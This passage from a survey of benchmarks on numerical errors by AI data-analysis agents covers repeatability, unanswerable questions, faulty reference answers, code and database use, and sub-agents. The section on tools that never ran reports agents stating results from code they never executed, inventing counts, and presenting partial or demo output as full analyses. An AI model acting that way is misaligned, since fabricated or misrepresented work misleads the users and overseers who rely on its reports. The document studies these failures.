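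The score, which Tamhane and colleagues call accuracy, was the number of correct combinations divided by the number of distinct combinations in the answer and the reference together. The researchers tested 15 configurations under four conditions, with five runs each. They measured repeatability with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean.

| Configuration | Mean score | Coefficient of variation |
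|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 0.10 | 2.00 |

Five non-negative scores can have a coefficient of at most 2, and they reach it only when four of them are zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning must therefore have scored zero in four of its five runs under every condition. The remaining run averaged about 0.5, so a user who saw only that run would have badly overestimated the agent. Some zeros may come from runs that produced no answer even after a retry.

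Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a great deal but seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse. A clearer prompt or extra summary tables barely changed the overall average, but weakening the traces that bad goods left in the data cut it from 0.41 to 0.23.

Łabędzki and colleagues combine quality and repeatability in one measure:

business utility = mean score × *e*<sup>−2.25 × *CV*<sup>0.88</sup></sup>

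Here *CV* is the coefficient of variation. The average configuration's score falls from 0.36 to 0.15 on this measure. The constants 2.25 and 0.88 come from research on how people feel about losing money, and nobody has shown that they describe the harm done by an unreliable analyst. The two original figures are therefore more informative than the combined one.

Low variation isn't evidence of accuracy either. GPT-5.4 mini with low reasoning scored zero in every run under three of the four conditions, which the study records as zero variation. The study covers only one business problem, but it shows that for that problem, a single good result from most of these configurations would have been a poor predictor of the next result.

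### Hidden patterns and open-ended findings

The supply-chain task requires an agent to find a pattern that is not written in any cell. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill across many kinds of pattern by planting a pattern in each of six public datasets and asking the agent to find it. The answer depends on the planted pattern, so remembering the original dataset helps the agent little.

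Some questions are about faults in the data, such as a label that really means "missing". Others are about how one column affects another. In a table of bike rentals, for example, the researchers might make the outcome rise with one column up to a certain value and then fall. The agent has to name the column and the value at which the outcome peaks.

Six models each answered 140 questions using Python. Overall, they correctly answered 83.8% of the questions about faults in the data but only 41.9% of those about effects between columns. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on effects between columns, at 71.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored lowest, at 18.8%.

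Code can calculate an effect exactly, but the agent has to decide which of many columns and methods to try. The wording of the question affected that choice. On questions about effects between columns, accuracy was 51.0% with statistical terms and 32.8% with business language. When Jia and colleagues gave the agents ready-made summaries and fitted curves as well as Python, accuracy on these questions rose from 41.9% to 68.0%, and the gap between the two wordings nearly closed.

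The scoring may be too strict for some of the answers marked wrong. A program calculates the reference value for a peak by fitting two smooth curves to the data and averaging their highest points, and the agent's value must be within 5% of that average. A flat-topped curve has no sharp peak, so a sound method could give a value outside that range.

DataGovBench separates answering questions from deciding what is worth reporting. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) collected 178 government datasets averaging 210,000 rows and wrote 211 sets of questions, more than half of which have several parts. An agent built for InfiAgent-DABench scored near zero in their preliminary tests, so success on the older benchmark did not carry over.

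Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53.4% of the individual parts correctly but got every part right in only 38.9% of the sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash got every part right in 39.3% of the sets, and the researchers examined its errors in detail.

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong filter | 32.4% |
| Mishandled dates or numbers stored as text | 23.2% |
| Mistake carried over from an earlier part | 8.7% |
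| Faulty chart | 6.8% |
| Wrong table | 4.3% |
| Misread data dictionary | 3.9% |

Many of the filter errors were double counting. A population table might have rows for men, women and the total, and the agent would add up all three. If the shop's database stored the "Both" rows alongside those for North and South, the same mistake would give second-quarter revenue of $23,200 instead of $11,600. Growth would still be 5.5%, because the mistake doubles both quarters, so the answer would count as correct on a benchmark that tested only the growth rate.

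Hasegawa and colleagues tested open-ended findings on six datasets that came with expert reports, comparing the agents' findings with the experts'. The best score for individual findings was 0.338 out of 1. GPT-4o also rated 280 pairs of findings from each of two agents on several scales from 1 to 5. The agents usually found the right topic, but no finding scored 3 or more for matching the expert's numbers.

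The researchers conclude that the agents cannot calculate specific values accurately, but comparing the agents' numbers with an expert's does not show this, because an agent may have reported a different number that was also correct. For example, if the expert gave an annual total and the agent gave a monthly average, the comparison would count a mismatch. The researchers would have had to check each number against the data to find out how many were hallucinations.

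### Questions the data cannot answer

Unanswerable questions give more direct evidence of numerical hallucination, because no specific answer has support. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,205 such questions, made from two existing benchmarks, InfiAgent-DABench and *AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the second of which was built from office workers' own tasks. The questions stayed the same, but the data no longer supported an answer.

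In most cases, the researchers removed something essential, such as a column, a file or a set of values. In the rest, they introduced a conflict. In the shop example, they might delete South's second-quarter orders, or list them as 200 in one place and 240 in another with no way to tell which is right. Ten experts then checked the questions.

A model judge sorted the replies into three groups, including full refusals, which give the right reason and no answer, and partial refusals, which mention the problem but still give an answer. The table combines the results from both sources.

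| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No valid refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 15% | 68% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 12% | 7% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 4% | 91% |

Some replies in the last column were empty or unusable, so they are not numerical hallucinations. About three quarters of the failures that Shi and colleagues examined on AIDABench questions were unsupported answers with no warning. Some partial refusals are not numerical hallucinations either. For example, the reply "South's orders are missing, but if they match last quarter's, revenue is $13,800" states its assumption, so it does not count as one under the definition used here.

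The eight models noticed missing data much more often than conflicting data. With half a point for each partial refusal, they scored 16.5% when something was missing and 0.5% when the data conflicted. This is probably because code that looks for a deleted column fails with an error, while code that reads one of two conflicting values runs normally, so an agent would have to look for conflicts deliberately. Prompts that warned about such problems improved the scores, but the scores remained low.

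In the second half of the benchmark, the researchers changed the data in ways that left the correct answer the same, then reran questions that a model had originally got right. Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 9.1% of them and GPT-5.5 on 13.2%. Some of these failures are probably ordinary variation between runs. But variation cannot explain all of them, because extra rows marked as not being real observations caused the most failures for every model, while reordering rows or columns had little effect.

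### Errors in reference answers

Reference answers can be wrong too. According to an audit that Ma, Shankar and colleagues cite, 52.8% of the items in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow, two widely used benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, contain errors.

Ma, Shankar and colleagues say that such errors inflate accuracy, but the errors can also lower it. If the reference answer for the shop's average order were $35, an agent that answered $33.14 would lose a point and one that made the simple-average mistake would gain one. In the worst case, every faulty item in BIRD Mini-Dev would have a wrong reference answer, and an agent that was always right would score only 47.2%. The effect depends on the kind of error, since a poorly worded question can still have the right reference answer. The error rates alone therefore can't be used to correct published scores.

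No agent correctly answered any of DAB's three questions about patents. Ma, Shankar and colleagues blame dates in many formats, which the agents' search patterns missed. esagduyu blames the questions, which don't specify a convention for the moving average or a level of the patent classification. If DAB dropped the three questions as faulty, GPT-5.5's score would rise from 57% to 61%.

ClickHouse's test took its reference answers from three models, not from people. Each model answered every question, and Brown used an answer as the reference if at least two agreed on it. All three agreed on just over half of the final questions. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished in the bottom third of the ranking, so many of the references for the remaining questions probably depend on the other two models. A model that shares their mistakes gets credit for them, and Brown acknowledges that nobody knows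 how often this happens.

### Why some tests are solved and others are not

Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, from November 2026, contrasts with these results. Plotly sells analytics software and wrote the 43-question test itself. GPT-4o passed 20 questions, GPT-5 passed 35 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 39. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have each answered all 43 correctly. Another vendor, the analytics company Hex, found that every combination of model and reasoning effort scored at least 50% on its own benchmark.

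| Test | Best score | Model | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotly | 100% | Four models | Passing once |
| SleuthBench, Python only | 80.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding the planted pattern |
| ClickHouse | 76.6% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Matching an answer that at least two models agreed on |
| AIDABench | 59.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Passing on the first attempt, including charts and files |
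| DAB | 57% | GPT-5.5 | Including the correct answer on the first attempt |
| AA-AnalystAgent | 54% | Claude Opus 5 | Being right on all five attempts |
| DataGovBench questions | 39.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Getting every part right |
| TrustDABench refusals | 24.2% | GPT-5.5 | Declining, with half credit for a partial refusal |

Only Plotly's test includes the latest models, which explains part of the gap but not all of it. The same model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed every question in Plotly's test but only 32.9% of attempts on GDP.xlsx.

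The choice of questions probably matters more. GDP.xlsx started from work that leading models had failed, and DataGovBench discarded questions on which four models all agreed. ClickHouse instead dropped 39 questions because its three models gave three different answers, which probably removed some of the hardest questions. None of these tests is a random sample of what managers ask, so none gives the error rate that a particular company should expect.

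Results on unanswerable questions can depend heavily on which questions are chosen. GPT-5 (August 2025) handled all five of Plotly's "impossible requests", whereas the newer GPT-5.5 fully declined only 17% of the questions in TrustDABench. TrustDABench's questions look normal, and the fault is somewhere in the data. A test is easier to pass when the request itself is obviously impossible.

The tests also differ in how ambiguous their questions are. When a question names the measure and the method, the agent mainly has to write correct code, which current models do well. The lower score for business wording in SleuthBench and the early misinterpretations in AA-AnalystAgent suggest that agents lose many points through misinterpretation before they calculate anything.

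For agents that query data with code, the amount of data matters less than how clean it is. GPT-5.5 scored 84% on DAB's stock-market dataset, which has 2,754 tables. It scored 18% on the software-vulnerability dataset, which has only six tables but includes 95 megabytes of free text.

The grading rule can change a score by 15 points or more for the same answers. GPT-5.5 scores 66% on AA-AnalystAgent if each attempt is counted separately, but 50% if a question counts only when all five attempts are right. Plotly's published scores come from one run of the test. A model with a 98% chance of passing each of the 43 questions would pass them all about 42% of the time, so an agent that gets one answer in 50 wrong could still get a perfect score.

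## Whether running code and querying databases reduces errors

An agent that can query the shop's database can have the database add $7,200 and $4,400, which avoids the arithmetic errors it might make when working in text. But it can still choose the wrong rows or formula, or miscopy the result into its answer.

Suppose the manager asks for the average order in each quarter, and the agent writes this query:

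```sql
SELECT quarter, AVG(average_order)
FROM sales
GROUP BY quarter;
```

The query is valid, but it takes the simple average and returns the false $35 for both quarters. The right query is:

```sql
SELECT quarter, SUM(orders * average_order) / SUM(orders)
FROM sales
GROUP BY quarter;
```

This query returns $27.50 and $33.14. Neither query produces an error message because, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an interpreter runs incorrect programs just as it runs correct ones. Copying errors are a separate risk, which systems such as SAGE try to control by restricting result tables to measured values.

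### Program-aided prompting

The idea of having a program do the calculation dates from 2022, when Gao, Madaan and colleagues, in *PAL*, showed a model a few maths problems with short Python programs as the worked solutions. The model then wrote a similar program for a new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it to get the answer. The comparison below uses the same model, OpenAI's Codex, for both methods.

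| Test | Reasoning in text | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard (the same problems with larger numbers) | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Counting objects in a list | 73.0% | 96.7% |

Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. They compared the model's written reasoning on 25 problems with and without the large number. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 cases, which suggests that the model usually set up the harder problems correctly but got the arithmetic wrong.

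Even when it wrote programs, the model got 28% of the GSM8K problems wrong. Python's grade-school arithmetic is reliable, so most of the wrong answers must have come from programs that calculated the wrong thing.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, reported an average gain of around 12% from a similar method on five sets of maths problems and three of financial questions. Codex is now obsolete and current models rarely fail at short sums, so the size of these gains is mostly of historical interest.

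Models that do arithmetic in text can still make errors that are easy to miss. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) gives an example in which a model reasoning in text calculated an average as 918.67, while a different system that ran code got the correct answer, 922. The wrong answer is off by only 0.4%, so it would pass most tolerances, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

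### The same model with and without code

To measure the effect of running code, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with and without code. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 questions about tables. The model read the table and answered in text in one version, and could also run Python in the other.

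| Model | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49.8% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen Plus | 11.8% | 54.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4.5% | 41.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.4% | 32.6% |

On the *RADAR* benchmark (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four of the five models improved by 10 to 42 percentage points when they could run code, but even the best was wrong on about 40% of the questions, because most of the tables contained deliberate faults. Experts wrote programs that damage up to 10% of a table's rows with faults such as missing values, placeholders like −1 or 9999, extreme outliers, mixed formats, and contradictions like a trip that ends before it starts. To answer correctly, the agent has to repair the damaged value if the rest of the table makes this possible, and leave out the row if not.

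In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of the faults from the difficulty of the calculation. Reviewers worked out the correct repairs for 154 of the questions, and three models answered these questions with the faulty tables and with the repaired ones.

| Model | Faulty table, text | Faulty table, Python | Repaired table, text | Repaired table, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
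| Qwen Plus | 16.2% | 46.8% | 29.2% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 18.8% | 47.4% | 37.0% | 97.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 35.7% | 25.3% | 67.5% | 92.9% |

The clearest evidence that running code reduces errors comes from the repaired tables, where Python cut the share of wrong answers from 33–71% to 2–7%. But the same models still got more than half of the questions wrong with Python when the faults were left in. Gu and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier with OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 100% on clean tables when it could run code but only 41% on damaged ones.

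The models with Python could take several turns, while the models without it had only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra turns. Gu and colleagues designed every fault to make a naive calculation fail, so the scores don't show how often faults in ordinary company data lead to wrong answers.

It isn't clear why MiniMax-M2.5 did worse with Python on faulty tables. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to list the faulty rows, 23% of MiniMax's replies were unusable when it had Python, compared with about 1% when it didn't. The model may have had trouble with the agent's command format, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Python helped it considerably on repaired tables.

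The programming language may also matter. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) compared SQL and Python in six model configurations that wrote analytics code without first writing out their reasoning. Accuracy was 8 to 16 points higher with SQL in all six.

### Why code does not fix faulty data

Suppose the shop's database has no average order for South in the second quarter and stores −1 instead. The correct query from the start of this section would still run, but it would count each of South's 200 orders as −$1. Total revenue would come to $7,000, and the query would return an average order of $20.00 instead of $33.14. A person looking at the table would notice the −1 immediately, but an agent that reads only the query's result would not see it. Since no order can be worth −$1, the data do not support the $20.00, so it is a numerical hallucination.

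When Zhang and colleagues marked every relevant fault in the table and told the models that the marked values were wrong, accuracy with Python rose by only 8 to 11 points, and these gains were small enough to be due to chance. The models still had to decide whether to correct each value or drop the row.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a more thorough procedure. The model first inspects five copies of the table, each with its rows in a different random order, because it tends to miss faults that are near the top of a table or far from each other. It then gets the combined list of suspected faults and detailed instructions for checking and repairing them in Python. This raised accuracy by 4 to 19 points over Python alone, although the smallest gain, for GPT-5 Mini, could be due to chance. The procedure takes at least five extra model calls per question, and even the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,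 answered only 67.7% of questions correctly with it.

### A database compared with web search

An agent also needs access to the right data. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) measured how much this matters using 500 questions, each about one published figure, such as a company's inventories at the end of 2020. All the agents could search the web, and some could also query a database from the financial data company Daloopa, using three tools that find the company, find the right data series and fetch the value for a given period.

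| Model | Web only | Web only, extended reasoning | Database | Database, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0% | 19.8% | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.2% | 70.8% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 81.8% | 86.0% |

Every configuration with the database beat every configuration without it. With the database and extended reasoning, the choice of model made little difference, and the top three were within two points of each other. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, rising from 19.8% to 90.8%, and Kim and Huang present this 71-point gain as their main finding.

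The database reduced numerical hallucinations, but by much less than the 71-point gap in accuracy. Claude's web search returned only short extracts, while the other two models could open whole pages and PDF files. Claude gave up in about 55% of cases and gave wrong figures in only about 25%. Gemini almost never gave up, so with an accuracy of 69.2% it gave wrong figures in about 30% of cases. Claude with web search may therefore have produced no more numerical hallucinations than Gemini, even though its accuracy was 49 points lower. With the database, at most about 9% of either model's answers were wrong figures.

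The test also favours the database, because the reference answers came from it. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which benefits from evidence that agents need structured data. They checked all 524 answers that the model judge had marked wrong in the database configurations and corrected 13 of them. They did not check the answers marked right, so the scores could be slightly too high. No question required a calculation, so the test covers finding numbers but not arithmetic.

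#### The 46 remaining errors

The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with the database and extended reasoning, still got 46 of the 500 questions wrong. Kim and Huang traced each error through the agent's tool calls.

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion about the period | 29 | 63.0% |
| Wrong data series | 9 | 19.6% |
| Other agent errors | 7 | 15.2% |
| Wrong sign | 1 | 2.2% |

In one case, the question asked for revenue in the fiscal year that ended in March 2023. Daloopa names fiscal years after the year they start in, so it files this one under 2022. The agent requested 2023 and got the revenue for the following year. Another question asked for the software company Domo's revenue forecast for a coming quarter, which was at least $56.5 million. A common wrong answer was $60 million, Domo's later forecast for the same quarter. Agents also chose the wrong data series, such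 as reporting gross production instead of net production.

Most of these errors are misattributed numbers. The shop would have the same problem if its financial year began in April and the agent assumed that "Q1" meant January to March.

Kim and Huang argue that documenting the database's labels better could fix nearly two-thirds of the errors. They did not test this, but the pattern of errors supports their argument. Claude's accuracy was about 96% for companies whose financial year ends in December, where the labels cause no confusion. It was only 65% for non-US companies whose year ends in March, although that figure is based on 17 questions. Companies' own databases are often poorly documented too, so agents that query them may well make the same kind of mistake.

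### Results from tools that never ran

A tool can prevent an error only if the agent uses it, and agents sometimes report results from tools they never ran. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often made up actions. In one conversation, the model claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer, although it had no way of doing this.

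In *VIDEE*, Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in data analysis. They ran ten sessions in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysed 2,000 news articles. In three of the six sessions that required a pipeline of several steps, the agent wrote the code but did not run it, then presented findings as if it had. In one report, it claimed that the articles mentioned Anthony Fauci 156 times and Kamala Harris 132 times, but it had invented both counts.

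Some sessions that ran code still produced unsound results. In another session, the agent joined all the articles into one text and cut it off at a million characters, so its counts covered only 500 to 700 of the 2,000 articles. In a third, it ran a demonstration script on 50 articles and presented the output as the full analysis. These numbers came from real code, so they would be harder to catch than the invented ones. Six pipeline sessions with one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are far too few to estimate an error rate, and that model is now well out of date.

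#### How often agents invent tool results

In a larger study, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) had thirteen models answer questions with simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Because the tools were simulated, Gurram could work out what each one should have returned. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but its answer stated a result that only a tool could have provided.

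The fabrication rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open-weight model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These are minimum figures because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge found.

The main cause was the software around the models. Each model was supposed to write a request for a tool, wait for the result and then answer. Some models instead wrote the request and a final answer in a single response. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could run, so the user got the model's predicted result. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran. In the shop's case, the agent would write a query for second-quarter revenue and immediately add "Revenue was $12,400."

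Developers can prevent much of this by making the model stop after each request. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with Gurram's software and in 93.5% with a standard interface for tool calls, so the rates apply to particular combinations of model and software. Most of the models are from 2024 and early 2025. In a small test with four OpenAI models, the rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. That difference could be due to chance, so simulated tools do not seem to be the cause.

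Newer agents still claim work they didn't do, as the *Into the Unknown* benchmark showed.

#### How scoring hid the problem

Gurram's results depended heavily on the scoring method. The benchmark's reference answers described the task without giving the right values (for example, "Weather analysis for Mumbai"), so a keyword check accepted an invented temperature as long as the answer mentioned Mumbai. By this check, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in 63.4% of runs. Gurram then wrote a program that checked whether the agent had called the right tools with the right inputs and whether the values in its answer matched the tools' output. By this second check, the model was right in 5.6% of the same runs, because it had almost never run a tool.

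The scoring method also changed the measured effect of an agent sending a tool one wrong input. Gurram compared normal runs with runs of the same tasks in which software secretly altered the first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester.

| Scoring method | Change in the error rate |
|---|---|
| Program that checks calls and values | +22.0 points |
| Majority vote of three model judges | +2.5 points |
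| Keyword check | −3.2 points |

Under the keyword check, wrong inputs even appeared to make the agents slightly more accurate. Gurram had used such methods in earlier versions of the study and withdrew several of those versions' claims because of the new scoring.

When the altered call ran without an error message, the error rate rose more, from 26.3% to 71.0%, because agents seldom noticed that the result was for the wrong city. A query for the wrong quarter would fail in the same way. If the agent asks for "Q1" instead of "Q2", the database returns $11,000 without an error message, and this is a plausible revenue figure for the shop.

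### Long outputs from many tools

The agents in these tests usually dealt with one table or a few short results. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to combine long outputs from many tools. It used 198 questions that people had asked a cryptocurrency assistant, such as "Which projects are trending on DEX volume today?" (a DEX is a decentralised exchange). Five models answered them using web search, market data and other tools. Software then split each answer into claims and checked each claim against the tool outputs.

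| Model | Directly supported | Derived from the outputs | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 70.2% | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.0% | 31.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.4% | 32.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 235B | 74.6% | 23.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.7% | 32.9% | 5.5% |

These rates are low per claim, but they add up in a long report. At a rate of 1.5%, an answer with 50 claims would have a 53% chance of containing at least one fabrication if the errors were independent.

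A claim backed by tool output can still be wrong, because tools can disagree or return old data. In one answer about coins reaching record prices, the agent gave a coin's previous record as $0.195, although another tool had returned $0.1812. It didn't mention the conflict or explain why it chose $0.195. Eswaran and colleagues found such unresolved conflicts in 6% to 10% of answers, and outdated or undated data in 5% to 17%. Between 10% and 16% of answers covered only part of the question or misread it, and a similar share left out an important risk or mechanism.

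These percentages come from a model that classified the answers, and its reliability is hard to judge. Eswaran and colleagues report that it matched human labels 93.45% of the time. But on average, it assigned each of the seven failure types to only about 7% of answers. If the human labelers assigned them about as rarely, and the accuracy figure covers every type for every answer, a classifier that never reported a failure would also have scored about 93%.

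The results still fit the pattern in the other studies, in which agents with working tools seldom make up a number entirely but often use a real one without checking whether it is current or whether another source contradicts it. The failure categories in the Data Agent Benchmark, mainly faulty code and wrong plans, also fit this pattern.

### Checking statistics against charts

A number can also be calculated correctly from the right data and still support a misleading conclusion. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, built a system called EDAgent to catch such cases. It works in four steps:

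1. A model writes code to calculate statistics, and the system runs it.
2. For each main finding, a model names something that could make it misleading, such as an outlier or a small subgroup.
3. The system draws a chart that would reveal the problem.
4. A model compares the chart with the finding, then keeps the original interpretation, qualifies it or reconsiders it.

In a dataset of car sales, the system calculated a correlation of −0.34 between horsepower and sales, which suggests that more powerful cars sell somewhat less well. The chart showed one outlier, the Dodge Viper, with about 450 horsepower and low sales. The other cars showed no clear trend, so the system warned that the correlation might depend on this one car. In a dataset of house prices, the average price rose from 4.95 million for three bedrooms to 5.73 million for four. The chart showed that a few expensive houses accounted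 for part of the rise and that the median changed much less.

A chart of the shop's average order value by region would stop the manager from concluding that customers everywhere were spending a fifth more.

The evidence that EDAgent works is weak. GPT-5.1 graded 87 of its reports and gave 87.4% of them full marks for factual accuracy, but only 52.9% got full marks for warning about problems in the data. GPT-5.1 also wrote and checked much of the content of those reports, so it was partly grading its own work. Fu and colleagues did not test a version without charts, so their results can't show how much the charts helped. The system also can't act on what it finds, so it never recalculated the car correlation without the Viper, which would have settled the question.

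A chart won't reveal an error in a query if both use the same wrong rows. If the agent draws its chart from a table that counts North twice, the chart will match the wrong total.

### Which errors tools remove and which they hide

| Form of error | Effect of running code or queries |
|---|---|
| Slips in arithmetic and counting | Almost eliminated |
| Invented numbers | Probably rarer, as long as the tool actually runs |
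| Wrong formula | Remains |
| Wrong rows, period or data series | Remains, and becomes the main source of error in simple lookups |
| Faults in the data | Remain, and are easier to miss if the agent never looks at the rows |
| Correct number with the wrong label | Remains |

Tools therefore reduce the number of errors, but the errors that remain can be harder to notice. A slip in mental arithmetic often leaves figures that don't add up, such as regional revenues of $7,200 and $4,400 next to a total of $11,500, but a query that counts one region twice gives figures that agree. A manager who knows the agent queried the database also has more reason to trust the answer, even though the query may have been wrong.

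People can read a query and run it again, which they can't do with a sum that a model worked out internally. The sentence "The average order stayed at $35" doesn't show how the agent got the figure, but anyone who knows that South had three times as many orders as North in the first quarter can spot the mistake in `AVG(average_order)`, which gives the regions equal weight. This only helps if the agent saves its queries and somebody checks them.

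## Whether dividing the work among sub-agents reduces errors

An agent that queries a database still has to choose the rows and the formula, and it may lose track of the question as query results and notes accumulate in its input. Some developers therefore divide the work among sub-agents, each with its own input and instructions. Whether this lowers the number of wrong figures depends on how they divide it and what the sub-agents pass back.

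### Three ways to divide the work

| Design | Example for the shop | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages in sequence | One sub-agent fetches the sales figures, another analyses them and another writes the report | Each has a single job and short instructions | Later stages build on an early mistake |
| Parallel sub-agents | One handles North's orders and another handles South's | Each reads a shorter input | Neither sees the whole shop, and the coordinator may combine their results wrongly |
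| Separate checker | One sub-agent answers and another reviews the answer | The reviewer has no stake in the original plan | The reviewer may share the mistake, or reject a correct figure |

Many systems mix these designs. In all of them, the sub-agents communicate through short messages, which can omit important information. For example, the sub-agent that fetches the sales figures might detect that South's last week is missing but pass on only the numbers. The sub-agent that writes the report then has no reason to mention the gap.

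A rough calculation shows that small losses at handovers can cancel the benefit of dividing the work. Suppose a single agent goes through four steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it gets the whole task right 81% of the time (0.95<sup>4</sup>). Dividing the work might raise the accuracy of each step to 97%, but if each of the three handovers also loses something essential 3% of the time, the success rate is still 81% (0.97<sup>7</sup>).

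### Combining partial results

Totals are the easiest figures to combine. One sub-agent reports North's $7,200, another reports South's $4,400, and the coordinator adds them to get $11,600. Rounding can still hide a change between quarters. If the sub-agents report "about $7,000" and "about $4,000", the coordinator gets $11,000, the same total as in the first quarter, and misses the growth.

A coordinator can introduce an error when it combines averages without weighting them. If two sub-agents report average order values of $48 and $22 for their regions, the coordinator may take the midpoint, $35, when the correct average, weighted by the number of orders in each region, is $33.14. Checking each sub-agent's work separately would not reveal the error, because both reported correct averages.

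An overall median cannot be calculated from the medians of the parts. Suppose North had three orders, of $40, $48 and $56, and South had three, of $20, $22 and $24. The regional medians are $48 and $22, and the overall median is $32. If North's smallest order had been $30 instead of $40, the regional medians would not change, but the overall median would be $27. Counts of distinct customers cannot be combined from regional totals either. If 120 different people bought in North and 150 in South, the shop had between 150 and 270 customers, depending on how many bought in both.

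| Figure wanted | What each sub-agent has to return |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | Its unrounded revenue |
| Average order | Its revenue and number of orders |
| Largest order | Its largest order |
| Standard deviation of orders | The number of orders, their sum and the sum of their squares |
| Median order | All its order values |
| Distinct customers | A list of customer identifiers |
| Best-selling product | Sales of every product, since the overall winner may be second in both regions |

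The parts also have to cover every row exactly once. Orders recorded under "Sth", for example, would go to neither regional sub-agent.

When the data are already in a database, a single query is usually safer than dividing the calculation among sub-agents. The query can return the median or the number of distinct customers directly. Parallel sub-agents make more sense when a model has to read text that a query can't interpret, such as thousands of customer complaints.

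### Parallel sub-agents on long texts

The Oolong benchmark, in which models count categories across a long document, is a task of this kind. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested a way to divide it. The software stores the document as a variable in a Python session and gives the main model, GPT-5, little more than the document's length and opening words. GPT-5 writes code that cuts the document into slices and sends them to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. The code can then store and count the replies, so no model has to add them up in text.

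Zhang and colleagues compared this with GPT-5 reading the document directly and with GPT-5 using code but no sub-agents. They also wrote a harder version of the task, Oolong-Pairs, in which the model must compare pairs of entries. Scores are out of 100, and costs are per question.

| Method | Oolong | Cost | Oolong-Pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| With code | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
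| With code and sub-agents | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| With sub-agents up to three levels deep | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

On Oolong, the whole improvement came from sub-agents, since code alone lowered the score. On the pairs questions, most of the gain came from code. The samples were small (50 questions for Oolong and 20 for the pairs), so the sub-agent system's 12-point lead over GPT-5 alone on Oolong could partly be due to chance. The system also cost three times as much as GPT-5 alone.

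Sub-agents did not always help. The score of another model, Qwen3-Coder, fell from 66.0 to 56.0 on questions about software code when it could call them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and describes models that made redundant sub-calls, broke the required answer format and used far more time and tokens.

### Five agents in sequence at Rakuten

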